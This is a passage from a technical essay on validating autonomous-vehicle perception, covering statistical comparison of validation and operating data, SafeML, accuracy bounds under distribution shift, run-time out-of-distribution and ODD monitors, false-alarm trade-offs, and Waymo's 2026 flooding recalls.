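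For the difference in altitude, the data had high coverage, filling 89.65% of the bins, but represented the target poorly. D was 1.04, about twice the level at which Stefani and colleagues consider the match a failure. Most of the data lay within 500 feet of zero, while the target was spread over 2,800 feet in each direction.

A second measure, Cramér's V, was 0.17 for the same data, which the paper rates as good, but that rating is doubtful. By the paper's formula, V is at least the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, so a value of 0.17 would mean that the distributions were nearly the same.

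The failing grade is not firm evidence against the data either, because the target was an assumption. The researchers chose a normal distribution using expert judgement. They acknowledge that real encounters cluster at small differences in altitude, so the data may have been more realistic than the target.

Stefani and colleagues also compare each input separately, which is not enough for driving. If 20% of a service's driving is at night and 20% is in rain, anywhere from 0% to 20% could be in rain at night. Validation data could match both figures and contain no examples of rain at night. Pairwise coverage would require at least one example, but would not require the proportion to match the service's.

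### Waymo and the flooded roads

A comparison by listed conditions cannot include a condition that nobody listed or labelled. The flooding that led Waymo to recall 3,791 vehicles in May 2026 does not appear to be an example, because the recall report points to a different fault.

On 20 April, an unoccupied Waymo vehicle drove into floodwater in San Antonio and was swept into a creek, according to AccuWeather's *Waymo suspends robotaxi service in 6 cities after floodwater incidents* (2026). The road had a 40 mph limit. Waymo told the regulator that the vehicle "detected potentially untraversable flood water and proceeded at reduced speed", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026). Waymo describes the defect as slowing but not stopping after detecting such water on higher-speed roads.

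Perception had therefore detected the water, and the fault apparently lay in the planner's response. This is an inference, because Waymo left the cause field blank. The word "potentially" also leaves it unclear whether perception gave the planner a useful estimate of the depth. Two months later, Waymo was more explicit about why vehicles had entered freeway construction zones at speed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) attributes that defect to prioritising the avoidance of other hazards, failing to recognise the zone, or both.

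The software could detect dangerous floodwater, so its developers must have anticipated it, but the vehicle handled the combination of deep water and a faster road badly. Validation data with floods only on slow streets and only dry weather on fast ones would contain each value but not that pair. Pairwise coverage would have required the pair if the list of conditions distinguished passable from impassable water. Even then, an open-loop perception test might have counted the encounter as a success, because the vehicle detected the water. Only a test that included the planner could have shown that the vehicle drove on.

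WPXI's *Recall alert* (2026) reports an earlier incident in San Antonio, on 4 April, in which another unoccupied Waymo had to be pulled from high water. The chronology in the recall report begins later, on 20 April.

As a first remedy, on the day of the incident, Waymo used weather-related controls and map changes to exclude more conditions in which its vehicles had an elevated risk of meeting a flooded, higher-speed road. NHTSA noted that the full remedy was still under development. In the reweighting calculation, the restriction reduces the share of encounters that involve floods but leaves the failure rate in those encounters unchanged. It also relies on forecasts and maps to predict where water will be.

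A month later, a storm in Atlanta showed the limits of that approach. Waymo told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that the flooding began before any flash flood advisory was issued (*Waymo Atlanta operations paused after robotaxis got stuck in flash floods*, 2026). One of the newspaper's videographers was in a Waymo that got stuck three times. She said it drove into one flooded road at normal speed and later chose the lane with more water. Her account suggests that perception may have been at fault, although the vehicle may have detected the water and misjudged its depth. Waymo said it would improve how the system detects and avoids flash floods. It did not answer the newspaper's question about flooding from other causes, such as a burst water main, which no weather control would predict.

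Excluding a condition also reduces availability, the share of time the vehicles can operate. On 18 November, Waymo paused its San Francisco service after cars had blocked flooded intersections (Engadget, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, it paused its Bay Area service again, before storms arrived (Los Angeles Times, *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms*, 2026).

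A developer can respond to such incidents by adding detail to the list. Adding water depth as an eleventh attribute with four values would raise the number of pairs from 720 to 880, which is manageable, and the number of full combinations to more than four million. The developer would also have to label water depth in the existing recordings, which may be impossible to judge from the images, and estimate how often a robotaxi meets each depth on each kind of road.

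## Comparing data statistically, and what similarity implies about failures

A developer can avoid some of this listing and labelling by comparing the sensor data directly. A program can report that last week's images differ from the validation data even if nobody thought of water depth in advance. *Failing Loudly* (Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton, 2018) describes the usual procedure. A program reduces each image or point cloud to a short series of numbers, called features. It then calculates a distance between the features of the two sets of data and compares it with a threshold to decide whether the sets differ by more than chance would explain.

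The program compares features because two sets of street photographs would have no image in common, even if one camera took both on the same road. A feature can be as simple as an image's average brightness or the number of lidar points within 20 m. Developers also use a neural network's internal features, which may number in the hundreds per image.

### Five ways to measure the difference

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance compares one feature at a time. For every value z, the program works out what share of each set lies at or below z, and it reports the largest difference between the two shares:

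KS = max |F₁(z) − F₂(z)|

Suppose every validation image has a brightness of 100, while 10% of operating images have a brightness of 20 and the rest have 100. At z = 20, the shares are 0% for validation images and 10% for operating images, so the distance is 0.1. The distance would also be 0.1 if the darker images had a brightness of 90, because this measure doesn't account for how far the values have moved.

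The Wasserstein distance takes that into account. It is the smallest average amount by which the values in one set would have to change to match the other set. In the first case, a tenth of the images would have to change by 80, so the distance is 8. In the second case it is 1.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) handles many features at once. A formula gives every pair of images a similarity, which is 1 if their features are identical and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The program then calculates

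MMD² = (average similarity within set 1) + (average similarity within set 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the sets)

If two sets of images come from the same distribution, the measured distance between them is close to 0. To set the threshold, the program mixes the images, splits them at random into two new sets and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If only 1% of these random splits produce a distance as large as the original one, chance is unlikely to explain the original difference. The method compares every image with every other, which is slow for large sets.

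The Fréchet distance, which developers of image generators often use, compares only the averages of the features and how they vary. For a single feature with means μ₁ and μ₂ and standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂, its square is (μ₁ − μ₂)² + (σ₁ − σ₂)². For many features, it is

d² = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

where each Σ is a table of how the features vary together and Tr adds up the table's diagonal. A few very unusual images among thousands hardly change the averages or the variation, so they hardly change the distance.

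The last method trains a classifier to tell the two sets apart. The developer splits each set in half, trains the classifier on the first halves and tests it on the second. If the sets are alike and the same size, the classifier should be right about 50% of the time. An accuracy clearly above 50% shows that the sets differ, and the developer can see what has changed by looking at the images the classifier most confidently assigns to the operating set.

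### What the features leave out

Rabanser and colleagues altered images from two public data sets, one of handwritten digits and one of small colour photographs, for example by rotating them or adding noise. They tested how often different features revealed the change. The most useful features overall were the output probabilities of a neural network trained to classify the images. With a sample of 50 test images, some or all of them altered, tests on these outputs detected 47% of the changes, compared with 26% for tests on the raw pixels and 11% for a classifier trained to tell the test sample from the original data. With 10,000 images, the figures were 79%, 72% and 67%.

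Detection also depended on how many of the images had changed. The table gives the share of changes detected by tests on the network's outputs.

| Share of images altered | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24% | 54% | 66% |
| 50% | 52% | 72% | 85% |
| 100% | 61% | 84% | 86% |

Even with 10,000 images, the tests missed a third of the changes that affected one image in ten. The conditions that matter most in a safety case affect far fewer than one image in ten.

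A comparison can reveal only differences that appear in the features. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that the inputs can change while the features stay the same, but suspect this is very unlikely unless someone arranges it. In perception, it can easily happen by accident. If a detector misses a person in a dark coat, its output is the same as for an empty road. A developer who used the detector's outputs as features would see slightly more apparently empty roads in the operating data and no sign of the missed people.

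Conversely, many differences are harmless. Rabanser and colleagues compared photographs of objects taken from one side with photographs taken from the other. Their test correctly reported a difference, but the network classified both sets equally well. They also found a difference between the official training and test sets of the handwritten digits, which are supposed to be alike. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right, which does not affect the network's accuracy.

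One suggested way to find out whether a difference is harmful is to label the images that look most typical of the new set and measure the network's accuracy on those. In experiments, this approximated the accuracy on the full set well, with labels for only one in 100 to one in 1,000 of the images.

The thresholds also assume that the images are independent. A thousand frames from one rainy evening can differ significantly from the validation data as a whole, even if the validation data contain many rainy evenings. Rabanser and colleagues leave correlated frames to future work.

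### SafeML

*SafeML* (Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues, 2020) proposes using such distances to monitor classifiers, which assign each input to a class, while a vehicle is driving. Before deployment, the developer stores the distribution of every feature for each class in the training data. During operation, the system collects inputs in a buffer and groups them by the class the classifier assigned, since nobody has labelled them. It then measures the distance between each group and the training data for that class. If the distance is small, the system accepts the classifier's output. If it is slightly too large, the system collects more data, and if it is much too large, the system asks a person to take over or uses another fallback.

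The first tests used simple artificial patterns and simulated attacks on a computer network. The distances were related to accuracy, but accuracy estimates based on them could be badly wrong. On one pattern whose two classes cannot be separated by a straight line, a linear classifier was right 59% of the time on average and 51% in the worst of ten trials. The estimate from the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance was 77%, and the estimate from another distance was 99%. Either error would lead a system to trust a classifier that was little better than guessing.

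In *Towards Improving Confidence in Autonomous Vehicle Software*, Aslansefat, Kabir and colleagues adapted the method to photographs of German traffic signs. Their version compares the colour values pixel by pixel and discards any distance that chance could explain. The Wasserstein distance failed to follow changes in accuracy until they added this second step, after which it gave the best accuracy estimate for three of five safety-critical signs. For the "yield" sign, an ordinary statistical lower limit on the accuracy gave a closer estimate.

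The test in *Keep your Distance* (Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues, 2022) makes the result look better than it is. The classifier misread 15 of 450 photographs of the 60 km/h sign, and the study compared the misread images, as a set, with images from the training data. On the road, nobody can separate the misread images from the rest. Only about one image in 30 would be misread, so the distance for the whole group would be much smaller.

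Farhad and colleagues addressed how many inputs the buffer needs and where to set the threshold, which earlier work had left open. They calculated how many samples a statistical test would need to distinguish the training data from the test data, then added a 30% margin to reach 120. Collecting that many took four seconds in the CARLA simulator. A vehicle travelling at 45 mph covers 80 m in that time, more than the 60 m range in the specimen claim. The developers of the traffic-sign version had already acknowledged that buffering may be too slow for sudden changes.

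In the simulator test, the classifiers judged whether a simulated driver was safe, moderate or dangerous, and did not have to recognise anything on the road. The samples they misclassified were, as a group, about four times as far from the training data as those they classified correctly. The researchers then tested whether SafeML could separate bad batches of 120 samples from good ones, but counted a batch as bad only if every sample in it was misclassified, and as good only if at least 80% were classified correctly. Even with this wide gap, the balance between correct and false alarms was much worse for the dangerous drivers than for the moderate ones.

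Farhad and colleagues repeated the test on traffic signs. Their network was 99.73% accurate, which left too few errors to study, so they treated one kind of sign as outside the network's scope. Most of the resulting errors involved that sign, and SafeML could separate the errors completely from the correct answers. This is evidence that the method detects an unfamiliar kind of sign when many examples of it arrive together, but much weaker evidence that it detects a network's ordinary mistakes.

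*Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) applies SafeML to a simulated platoon, a line of vehicles that follow one another closely, in which each vehicle reads speed-limit signs. SafeML compares a single image with the training images of the class the network assigned to it, and marks the reading as unreliable if the difference is significant in any of the three colour channels. A Bayesian network, which calculates probabilities from linked pieces of evidence, then combines this result with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the vehicle ahead and the quality of the sensor data.

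When SafeML marked a reading as unreliable, the Bayesian network rated a critical perception failure as the most likely state, even if speed and distance were normal. But the paper lists only ten cases with SafeML switched on. SafeML marked eight of those readings as unreliable, of which six were wrong and two were false alarms. Even if the researchers had drawn the six wrong readings at random, catching all six would be consistent with missing up to 39% of wrong readings. Arshadizadeh and colleagues mention occasional misses. They consider the false alarms harmless because the fallback keeps the platoon moving, but that reasoning would not apply to a robotaxi that stops in traffic after every false alarm.

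None of these four papers tests a pedestrian detector on recorded drives, so SafeML's value for the specimen claim is unknown.

### Three kinds of distribution shift

The distance between validation and operational data has different implications for failures depending on what has changed. Statisticians describe a data set by how often each input x occurs with each correct label y, and distinguish three ways these frequencies can differ between validation and operation.

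In a covariate shift, some inputs become more or less common, but the correct label for each input stays the same. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, give the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and used at night. They also list causes such as a worn camera mounting that vibrates, more fog than the designers expected, and training data that leave out situations too dangerous to record.

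In a label shift, the classes change in frequency, but each class looks the same as before. For example, there may be more pedestrians outside a school at the end of the day, but they look like the pedestrians in the validation data.

In a concept shift, the same input has a different correct label. This can happen if a country changes the meaning of a road sign. It can also happen without any change on the road, if the team that labels the validation data counts a person pushing a bicycle as a cyclist but the safety claim is based on a definition that makes her a pedestrian. Comparing unlabelled images cannot reveal a concept shift, because the images have not changed.

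The survey *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2024) concludes that researchers do not yet know how such shifts affect safety. For a covariate shift, however, simple mathematics gives a limit on the effect.

### From a distance to a failure rate

Let f(x) be the probability that the system fails on input x. The failure rate in validation or in operation is the average of f, weighted by how often each input occurs there:

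F_val = Σ P_val(x) f(x)

F_op = Σ P_op(x) f(x)

If each input has the same correct label in both places, f is also the same, and only the weights differ. In the worst case, the system fails on every input that is more common in operation and on no others. The two failure rates then differ by exactly the total variation distance (TV), which the previous section used to compare lists of conditions. In every other case they differ by less, so

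F_op ≤ F_val + TV

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues also explain this distance as the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to any group of conditions. At a distance of 0.05, no group's probability can differ by more than five percentage points between the two distributions, including the group of inputs on which the system fails.

This limit is useful only if the distance is small compared with the failure rate in the claim. Suppose the claim permits one failure in a million inputs, but one operating input in 1,000 shows a condition absent from the validation data, perhaps a person wading through floodwater, and the system always fails on it. Suppose also that the two distributions are otherwise identical. Most people would call the resulting distance of 0.001 an excellent match, but the condition adds 0.001 to the failure rate, 1,000 times the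 permitted rate.

The developer would have to draw about 3,000 operating inputs at random to have a 95% chance of including the condition at least once. One unusual image among 3,000 would hardly affect any of the distances described above. Even if a feature separated the condition perfectly from everything else, the expected Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance would be only 0.001. With 10,000 inputs in each set, chance alone produces distances of up to about 0.019 in 95% of comparisons. Each set would need about 3.7 million independent inputs before a distance of 0.001 reached the usual threshold.

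A trained classifier does no better, because its best possible accuracy on two sets of equal size is (1 + TV)/2, which here is 50.05%. In a test on 10,000 images, the standard error is half a percentage point, ten times the 0.05-point advantage over guessing that the developer is trying to detect.

To use the limit, the developer also needs an upper bound on the total variation distance between the inputs. Distances between features cannot provide one, because reducing images to features can hide differences but not create them. A classifier's failure to tell the sets apart does not provide one either, because the classifier may be poor.

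Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, include this worst case in a safety argument. They assume that the system fails on every input outside its intended scope, so that

p_fail ≤ p_test(1 − p_out) + p_out

where p_test is the upper limit on the failure rate from testing and p_out is the probability that an input is out of scope. In their example, a system has to recognise stop signs in Germany and may miss at most 0.2% of them. The developer wants 99.99% confidence and has 100,000 test images, so the system may miss up to 148 signs in the test. Allowing for a 0.05% chance that the vehicle has crossed into France or met a redesigned sign lowers the permitted failure rate in the test to 0.15%. That reduces the permitted number of misses to roughly 105.

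The calculation works because the target is modest. If the target were one failure in a million inputs, a p_out of 0.05% would be 500 times too high. Kläs and colleagues add that developers usually cannot derive p_out from statistics alone and must rely partly on cautious expert estimates. Their formula is meant for inputs outside the ODD, but Hodge and colleagues point out that training data can also lack inputs from inside the ODD, such as a rare road sign. The same calculation applies if that sign is also missing from the validation data.

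### Importance weighting

When the developer knows how the inputs differ, it is better to correct for the difference than to assume the worst. Importance weighting does this for a covariate shift. Each validation input receives the weight

w(x) = P_op(x)/P_val(x)

and the estimated failure rate in operation is

F̂_op = (1/n) Σ w(xᵢ) ℓ(xᵢ)

where n is the number of validation inputs and ℓ(xᵢ) is 1 if the system failed on the i-th input and 0 otherwise. This is the calculation by which developers correct a simulation that contains too many dangerous situations, applied here to recorded data. Developers can estimate the weights without a list of conditions by training a classifier to tell the two sets apart. If the sets are the same size and the classifier gives an image a probability c of coming from operation, its weight is c/(1 − c).

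Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. A common measure of the loss is the effective sample size:

n_eff = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

In the earlier reweighting example, night rain made up 10% of 10,000 validation encounters but 40% of operation. Each encounter in night rain therefore has a weight of 4, and each one in clear daylight 0.67. The effective sample size is 5,000, but this understates the loss of information. Because most of the misses occurred in the heavily weighted night rain, the standard error of 0.18 percentage points calculated earlier is what a developer would get from only about 2,700 representative encounters.

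The effective sample size can be seriously misleading for rarer conditions. Suppose a condition makes up one in 1,000 encounters in operation, but occurs only once in a validation set of 100,000 encounters. That encounter has a weight of 100, and the effective sample size is still about 91,000. If the system fails in it, the estimated failure rate rises by 0.001, and if the system succeeds, the condition adds nothing to the estimate. The estimate therefore depends on this one encounter, which the effective sample size does not show.

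### A limit that needs labels

Importance weighting and the total variation limit both assume that each input keeps its correct label. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A Theory of Learning from Different Domains*, derived a limit that does not need this assumption. For a model that gives yes-or-no answers, such as whether an image contains a pedestrian, it can be written as

F_op ≤ F_val + D + λ

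D is similar to the total variation distance but considers only groups of inputs on which two models of the same family would disagree. It may therefore exclude differences that could not affect the output of any such model, such as the shape of distant clouds. Developers can estimate D from unlabelled images, but the estimate still has sampling error.

The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of error rates on the two sets that any single model in the family could achieve. It is large when the labels follow different rules in the two sets, because no single model can then be right on both. Measuring λ requires correct labels for the operating data, and a developer with enough of those could measure the failure rate directly.

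Even a small λ is too large to support a claim that the failure rate is very low. If the best model would be wrong on 0.5% of the inputs in each set, λ is 1%, and the upper limit on the failure rate cannot be below 1%.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

Other methods aim for a good estimate instead of a guaranteed limit. *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (Garg, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) presents one such method, average thresholded confidence, which uses the model's own confidence scores. Suppose a classifier is right on 99% of the labelled validation images. The developer finds the confidence score that 99% of those images exceed. If 97% of the operating images exceed the same score, the estimated accuracy in operation is 97%. In tests on several public datasets of images and other data, the method's estimates were two to four times as accurate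 as those of earlier methods.

The same paper also proves that no such method can work in general. Identifying a model's accuracy on unlabelled data is as hard as identifying the best possible model for those data, so every method depends on assumptions about the shift, stated or not. For example, two cities could produce exactly the same images even though a dark shape beside the road is always a bush in one and sometimes a person in the other. A detector that reports no pedestrian there is right in the first city and sometimes wrong in the second, but any method that uses only the images and the detector's output must give the same accuracy estimate for both.

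Average thresholded confidence works as long as the model becomes less confident when it makes more mistakes. Garg and colleagues developed the method for classifiers, which give every input an answer and a score. A detector that misses a person completely, however, may output no candidate for that person, so there is no low score to count.

### Which claims similarity can support

The table applies the total variation limit to three claims, assuming that each input keeps its correct label and that the developer has established, by some method, a distance of 0.001.

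| Failure rate in validation | Highest possible failure rate in operation | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.1% | 1.05 times |
| 0.1% | 0.2% | 2 times |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 1,000 | about 1,000 times |

The similarity argument is sound and useful for the first claim. A developer can rely on validation data that closely resemble operation to check whether a detector misses about 2% of pedestrians in single frames. These estimates are enough for many engineering decisions, such as choosing between two detectors or deciding whether a new camera has made perception worse.

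Statistical comparison is also a good way to detect when validation data no longer apply. If a software update changes the colours in every image, or a service expands to a city with different street lighting, a few hundred images may be enough to reveal the difference. Labelling the most unusual images then shows whether the difference matters. An alarm from such a comparison is strong evidence that something has changed, but the absence of one shows only that no large change has affected the chosen features.

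A developer would need about 30 million independent operating encounters to rule out an unseen condition common enough to make the specimen claim false, as many as for testing the failure rate directly. The encounters would not need labels at first, but a person or a program would still have to recognise any that contained the unseen condition.

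## Monitors that check the sensor input and the driving conditions

When a vehicle approaches a pedestrian, the frame it has just recorded has to be assessed immediately. Comparing data sets takes hundreds of images or more, but a run-time monitor can assess a single frame. It turns an input into a score, compares the score with a threshold, and produces an output, such as a warning to the driver or a command to slow down. Three kinds of monitor check what goes into perception. Sensor-health checks look for dirt, glare, fog and faults that impair a sensor. Operational design domain (ODD) checks compare the driving conditions with the permitted ones. Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors look for inputs unlike the training data.

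### Dirt, glare and fog

Mud on a camera lens stays in the same place in the image while the street moves past. A program detects it by dividing the image into blocks and measuring how much each block changes over a few seconds. If too many blocks stay the same, the system washes the lens, and if that does not help, it stops relying on the camera. This check works only while the vehicle is moving.

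To detect glare, the program can count the pixels that have reached maximum brightness. A limit on that count for the whole image could still allow enough glare to hide a pedestrian, so the monitor also needs a much stricter limit for the part that shows the road ahead. The pedestrian in the earlier example, 60 m away, filled 150 of the image's 470,000 pixels. Glare covering 1% of that image would fill about 30 times as many pixels, and a low sun straight ahead would put the glare where the vehicle is going.

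Fog reduces contrast with distance. The usual formula is Koschmieder's law:

C(d) = C₀ e^(−βd)

where C₀ is an object's contrast seen from close up, d is its distance and β is larger in denser fog. Meteorologists define visibility as the distance at which 5% of the contrast remains, which is about 3/β.

Suppose tests show that a detector needs at least 20% of the original contrast. If the monitor estimates that visibility is 100 m, β is 0.03 and the detector works up to about 54 m. This is less than the 60 m in the specimen claim, so the monitor slows the vehicle. At 30 mph the vehicle would need only about 35 m, by the same reasoning that gave 60 m at 45 mph. If visibility falls below about 65 m, even 30 mph is too fast.

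Estimating β is the difficult step. A program can measure how quickly lane markings fade with distance, but some roads have no markings, and a dust cloud may begin 50 m ahead and leave the nearby markings clear. Lidar or radar gives the monitor a second source of information. For example, a car that appears in the radar data but not in the image suggests a problem with the camera.

These checks cover only the signal. Uber's sensors in Tempe reported no failure, so a sensor-health check would probably have raised no alarm there.

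### Checking the permitted conditions

An ODD check needs a measurement for each condition in the ODD. For the specimen claim, the vehicle could compare its position with the map, the speed limit with 45 mph, and rain and light sensor readings with limits set by the developer. A useful monitor also warns when the vehicle is about to leave the permitted conditions, because a vehicle that detects heavy rain only after driving into it has to stop there. Developers can set two thresholds, for example ending service at 8 mm of rain an hour and resuming it below 6 mm, so that the vehicle does not repeatedly stop and restart service.

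Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, distinguish system-level checks, which use quantities such as position, speed and weather, from input-level checks, which use properties of the image itself, such as brightness and contrast. Their application is a neural network that finds the runway in pictures taken from a landing aircraft. The aircraft's position determines how the runway should look in the picture, so engineers can translate limits on the approach into limits on the runway's shape in the image.

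The two checks can give different results. Light rain may be within a car's ODD while spray from a lorry makes the image as poor as in a downpour. A rain sensor then detects only permitted conditions, and only a check on the image can raise an alarm. Dario and colleagues also point out that leaving the ODD is not necessarily dangerous. Perception may work less well outside the ODD, but it may also work just as well on roads the developer has not approved.

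An ODD check is easy to explain and test because an engineer can read each limit. However, it covers only conditions that someone listed and that the vehicle can measure or receive information about in time. In Atlanta, Waymo's weather controls did not pick up the conditions in time.

### Three ways to score an unusual image

The developer fits an out-of-distribution (OOD) detector to the training data, without needing a list of conditions, and the detector scores how unusual each new input is. The example below uses invented numbers and applies several detectors to one image. A camera has photographed a person pushing a bicycle through fog, and a network has to classify that part of the image as pedestrian, cyclist, vehicle or background.

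The simplest score uses the network's confidence. The network gives each class k a number zₖ, and the softmax formula converts these numbers into values that add up to 1:

pₖ = e^(zₖ) / Σ e^(zⱼ)

The monitor takes the largest softmax value and raises an alarm if it is below a threshold, say 0.9. For the foggy image, the network produces scores of 5 for background, 1 for pedestrian, 0 for cyclist and −1 for vehicle. The softmax value for background is 148.4/152.5, or 0.97. The monitor therefore raises no alarm, although the network has missed the pedestrian.

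Softmax depends only on the differences between the numbers. The values 10, 6, 5 and 4 would also give 0.97, so the softmax score does not distinguish a strong response from a weak one. The energy score instead uses log Σ e^(zⱼ), which is 10.0 for the strong response and 5.0 for the foggy image. If clear training images usually score about 10 and the threshold is 7, the energy monitor raises an alarm for the foggy image.

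Another approach measures how far the image's features lie from those of the training images. The Mahalanobis distance takes into account how much each feature normally varies:

D² = (f − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f − μ)

Here f contains the features of the new image, μ contains the average features of the training images in the class that fits best, and Σ describes how those features vary together. For two uncorrelated features, D² is the sum of their squared distances from the average, measured in standard deviations. If the foggy image is 1.5 standard deviations from the average on one feature and 4 on the other, D² is 2.25 + 16 = 18.25. If the features follow a normal distribution, 95% of ordinary images have a D² below 5.99. A monitor with 5.99 as its threshold therefore raises an alarm for the foggy image.

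The third method uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image to a few numbers and then rebuilds it. It has learned to do this only with the training images, so it should rebuild unfamiliar ones less accurately. The monitor compares the original and rebuilt pixels and raises an alarm if the average difference is too large. This method may miss fog, because a blurred, grey image contains little detail and can be easy to rebuild.

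Most of these methods come from image classification, and Dario and colleagues note that researchers have proposed very few for object detection. The difference matters because a detector that misses a person may produce no class scores to check, which also limits average thresholded confidence. A monitor can still score the whole image, but one distant person has little effect on that score.

### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

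An unusual image is dangerous only if the network gets it wrong. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) argues that a monitor's real task is to find wrong outputs. It defines a model's scope as the set of inputs for which the model's output is correct. Any other input is out of model scope (OMS), even if it resembles the training data. The same photograph may be within one network's scope and outside another's, but whether it is out-of-distribution (OOD) depends only on the task and the training data.

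An out-of-distribution (OOD) detector can flag images that the network interprets correctly and accept images that it gets wrong. If the network correctly recognises a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume, an alarm about the unusual image stops the vehicle unnecessarily and reduces its availability. The dangerous mistake is to accept an image in which the network has missed a person in an ordinary dark coat, which the detector may do because the training data contain many similar images.

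Guérin and colleagues also show that it is difficult to say what counts as out of distribution (OOD). Researchers use the term for objects of an unknown class, familiar objects under changed conditions, and images that an attacker has altered to cause an error. When conditions change gradually, there is no natural point at which an image becomes OOD. Guérin and colleagues brightened a set of small photographs in steps, and a network's accuracy fell from 94% to 80%, then to 55% and 38%. Anyone who builds a test for OOD detectors has to decide at which step the images become OOD.

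Their accuracy figures let us calculate how well a perfect OOD detector would find errors. Suppose half the test images are originals, half are brightened, and the detector rejects every brightened image and no others.

| Accuracy on brightened images | Share of all errors the monitor catches | Share of rejected images that were errors |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 76% | 20% |
| 55% | 88% | 45% |
| 38% | 91% | 62% |

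In the first row, this monitor accepts a quarter of the images that the network misclassifies, and four out of five images it rejects had been classified correctly. The monitor still has a perfect score on the usual measure in all three rows.

The mix of images also makes the monitor look more effective than it is. If only one image in 100 is brightened, and the network's accuracy on brightened images is 55%, the same perfect detector catches 7% of all errors. The network makes the rest on ordinary images, because there are so many more of them.

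Guérin and colleagues tested whether this happens with real monitors. They combined each of three public sets of small images with nine sets of unusual images: three with unknown classes, three with brightness changes, blur or coarse pixels, and three with attacks. Using two networks, they compared six monitors, including the softmax, energy and Mahalanobis scores, in the resulting 54 test situations. They found that very good OOD results can give a false impression of safety, and that ranking monitors by OOD results does not identify the one that detects errors best.

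They also found that monitors worked better when fitted only to training images that the network classifies correctly after training, a change that takes little extra work. Developers normally fit a monitor to all the training data, including the misclassified images, which teaches it to treat some errors as normal.

The experiments show that OOD results are not evidence that a monitor catches errors. Because they involved classifying small images, they do not show how many dangerous misses an OOD detector would catch in traffic. The developer has to run the perception system on labelled data and count how many of its errors trigger an alarm. If one frame in 10,000 contains an error, showing that the monitor misses at most 5% of errors takes about 600,000 independent labelled frames, by the same calculation as for the overlap between two sensor channels.

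### Combining the three

Dario and colleagues separate the tasks so that they overlap less. They count an input as an OOD threat only if it is within the ODD but unlike the training data, and they leave inputs outside the ODD to the ODD check. OMS monitors use the model's internal states or its outputs to look for signs that it is failing. Applied to driving, the division might look like this:

| Situation | Which monitor should react |
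|---|---|
| Heavy snow in a service approved only for rain | ODD check |
| A fallen scaffold on an approved street in clear weather | OOD detector |
| A person in a dark coat, common in the training data, whom the detector misses | OMS monitor |

Dario and colleagues found that the categories of monitor complemented each other on the runway task. The driving examples also show that no single check is enough, because an ODD check cannot react to a scaffold that nobody listed, and an OOD detector is unlikely to react to a coat that resembles the training data.

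Each added monitor also produces false alarms. Suppose each of the three wrongly rejects 5% of the frames that perception handles correctly. If they always reject the same frames, the vehicle loses 5% of those frames. If their false alarms are independent, it loses 14%, and if they never coincide, 15%. A developer can lower each monitor's false-alarm rate to compensate, but each will then detect fewer failures.

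### Why most alarms are false

Even a monitor that sounds accurate produces mostly false alarms when failures are rare. Suppose perception fails in one frame in 10,000, and the monitor detects 95% of failures but also raises an alarm on 5% of good frames. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an alarm is true is

(0.95 × 0.0001) / (0.95 × 0.0001 + 0.05 × 0.9999) ≈ 0.0019

Only about one in 530 alarms is true. At ten frames a second, the monitor raises 1,800 false alarms an hour, or one every two seconds.

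Raising the threshold reduces false alarms, but more failures go undetected. The next table shows this trade-off for the same monitor, assuming the scores of good and bad frames both follow normal distributions with equal spread.

| False-alarm rate per good frame | Failures detected | False alarms per hour | Share of alarms that are true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 95% | 1,800 | 1 in 530 |
| 1% | 83% | 360 | 1 in 120 |
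| 0.1% | 58% | 36 | 1 in 18 |
| 0.01% | 33% | about 4 | 1 in 4 |

If the developer reduces false alarms to about four an hour, the monitor misses two-thirds of failures. Even at that rate, a robotaxi that brakes at every false alarm would be hard to put into service.

Researchers often report the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a randomly chosen bad frame scores higher than a randomly chosen good one. This measure does not depend on a threshold, so it is 0.99 for every row of the table. But a vehicle has to use a particular threshold, and the developer can choose it sensibly only if they know how common failures are and the consequences of an alarm.

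If false alarms are independent, requiring several alarms in a row before the vehicle responds makes mistaken responses rarer. At a false-alarm rate of 5% per frame, a run of five would then start only about once in 90 hours. However, something that makes one good frame look unusual, such as an advertising screen at a junction, is probably still there in the next frame. Waiting for five frames also takes half a second, during which a vehicle at 45 mph travels 10 m. The vehicle can make false alarms less disruptive by responding gently at first, for example by easing off the accelerator.

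### Setting a threshold for the unknown

The developer also has to set the threshold before knowing which unusual inputs the vehicle will meet. Choosing it on ordinary images controls only the false-alarm rate. If the developer tunes it on fog and blur, it may work well for those and badly for floodwater. Dang, Delmas and colleagues point out in *Can We Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) that the few studies of threshold choice usually assume that the data met in operation resemble the training data. This assumption is poorly suited to a monitor meant to protect against unforeseen inputs.

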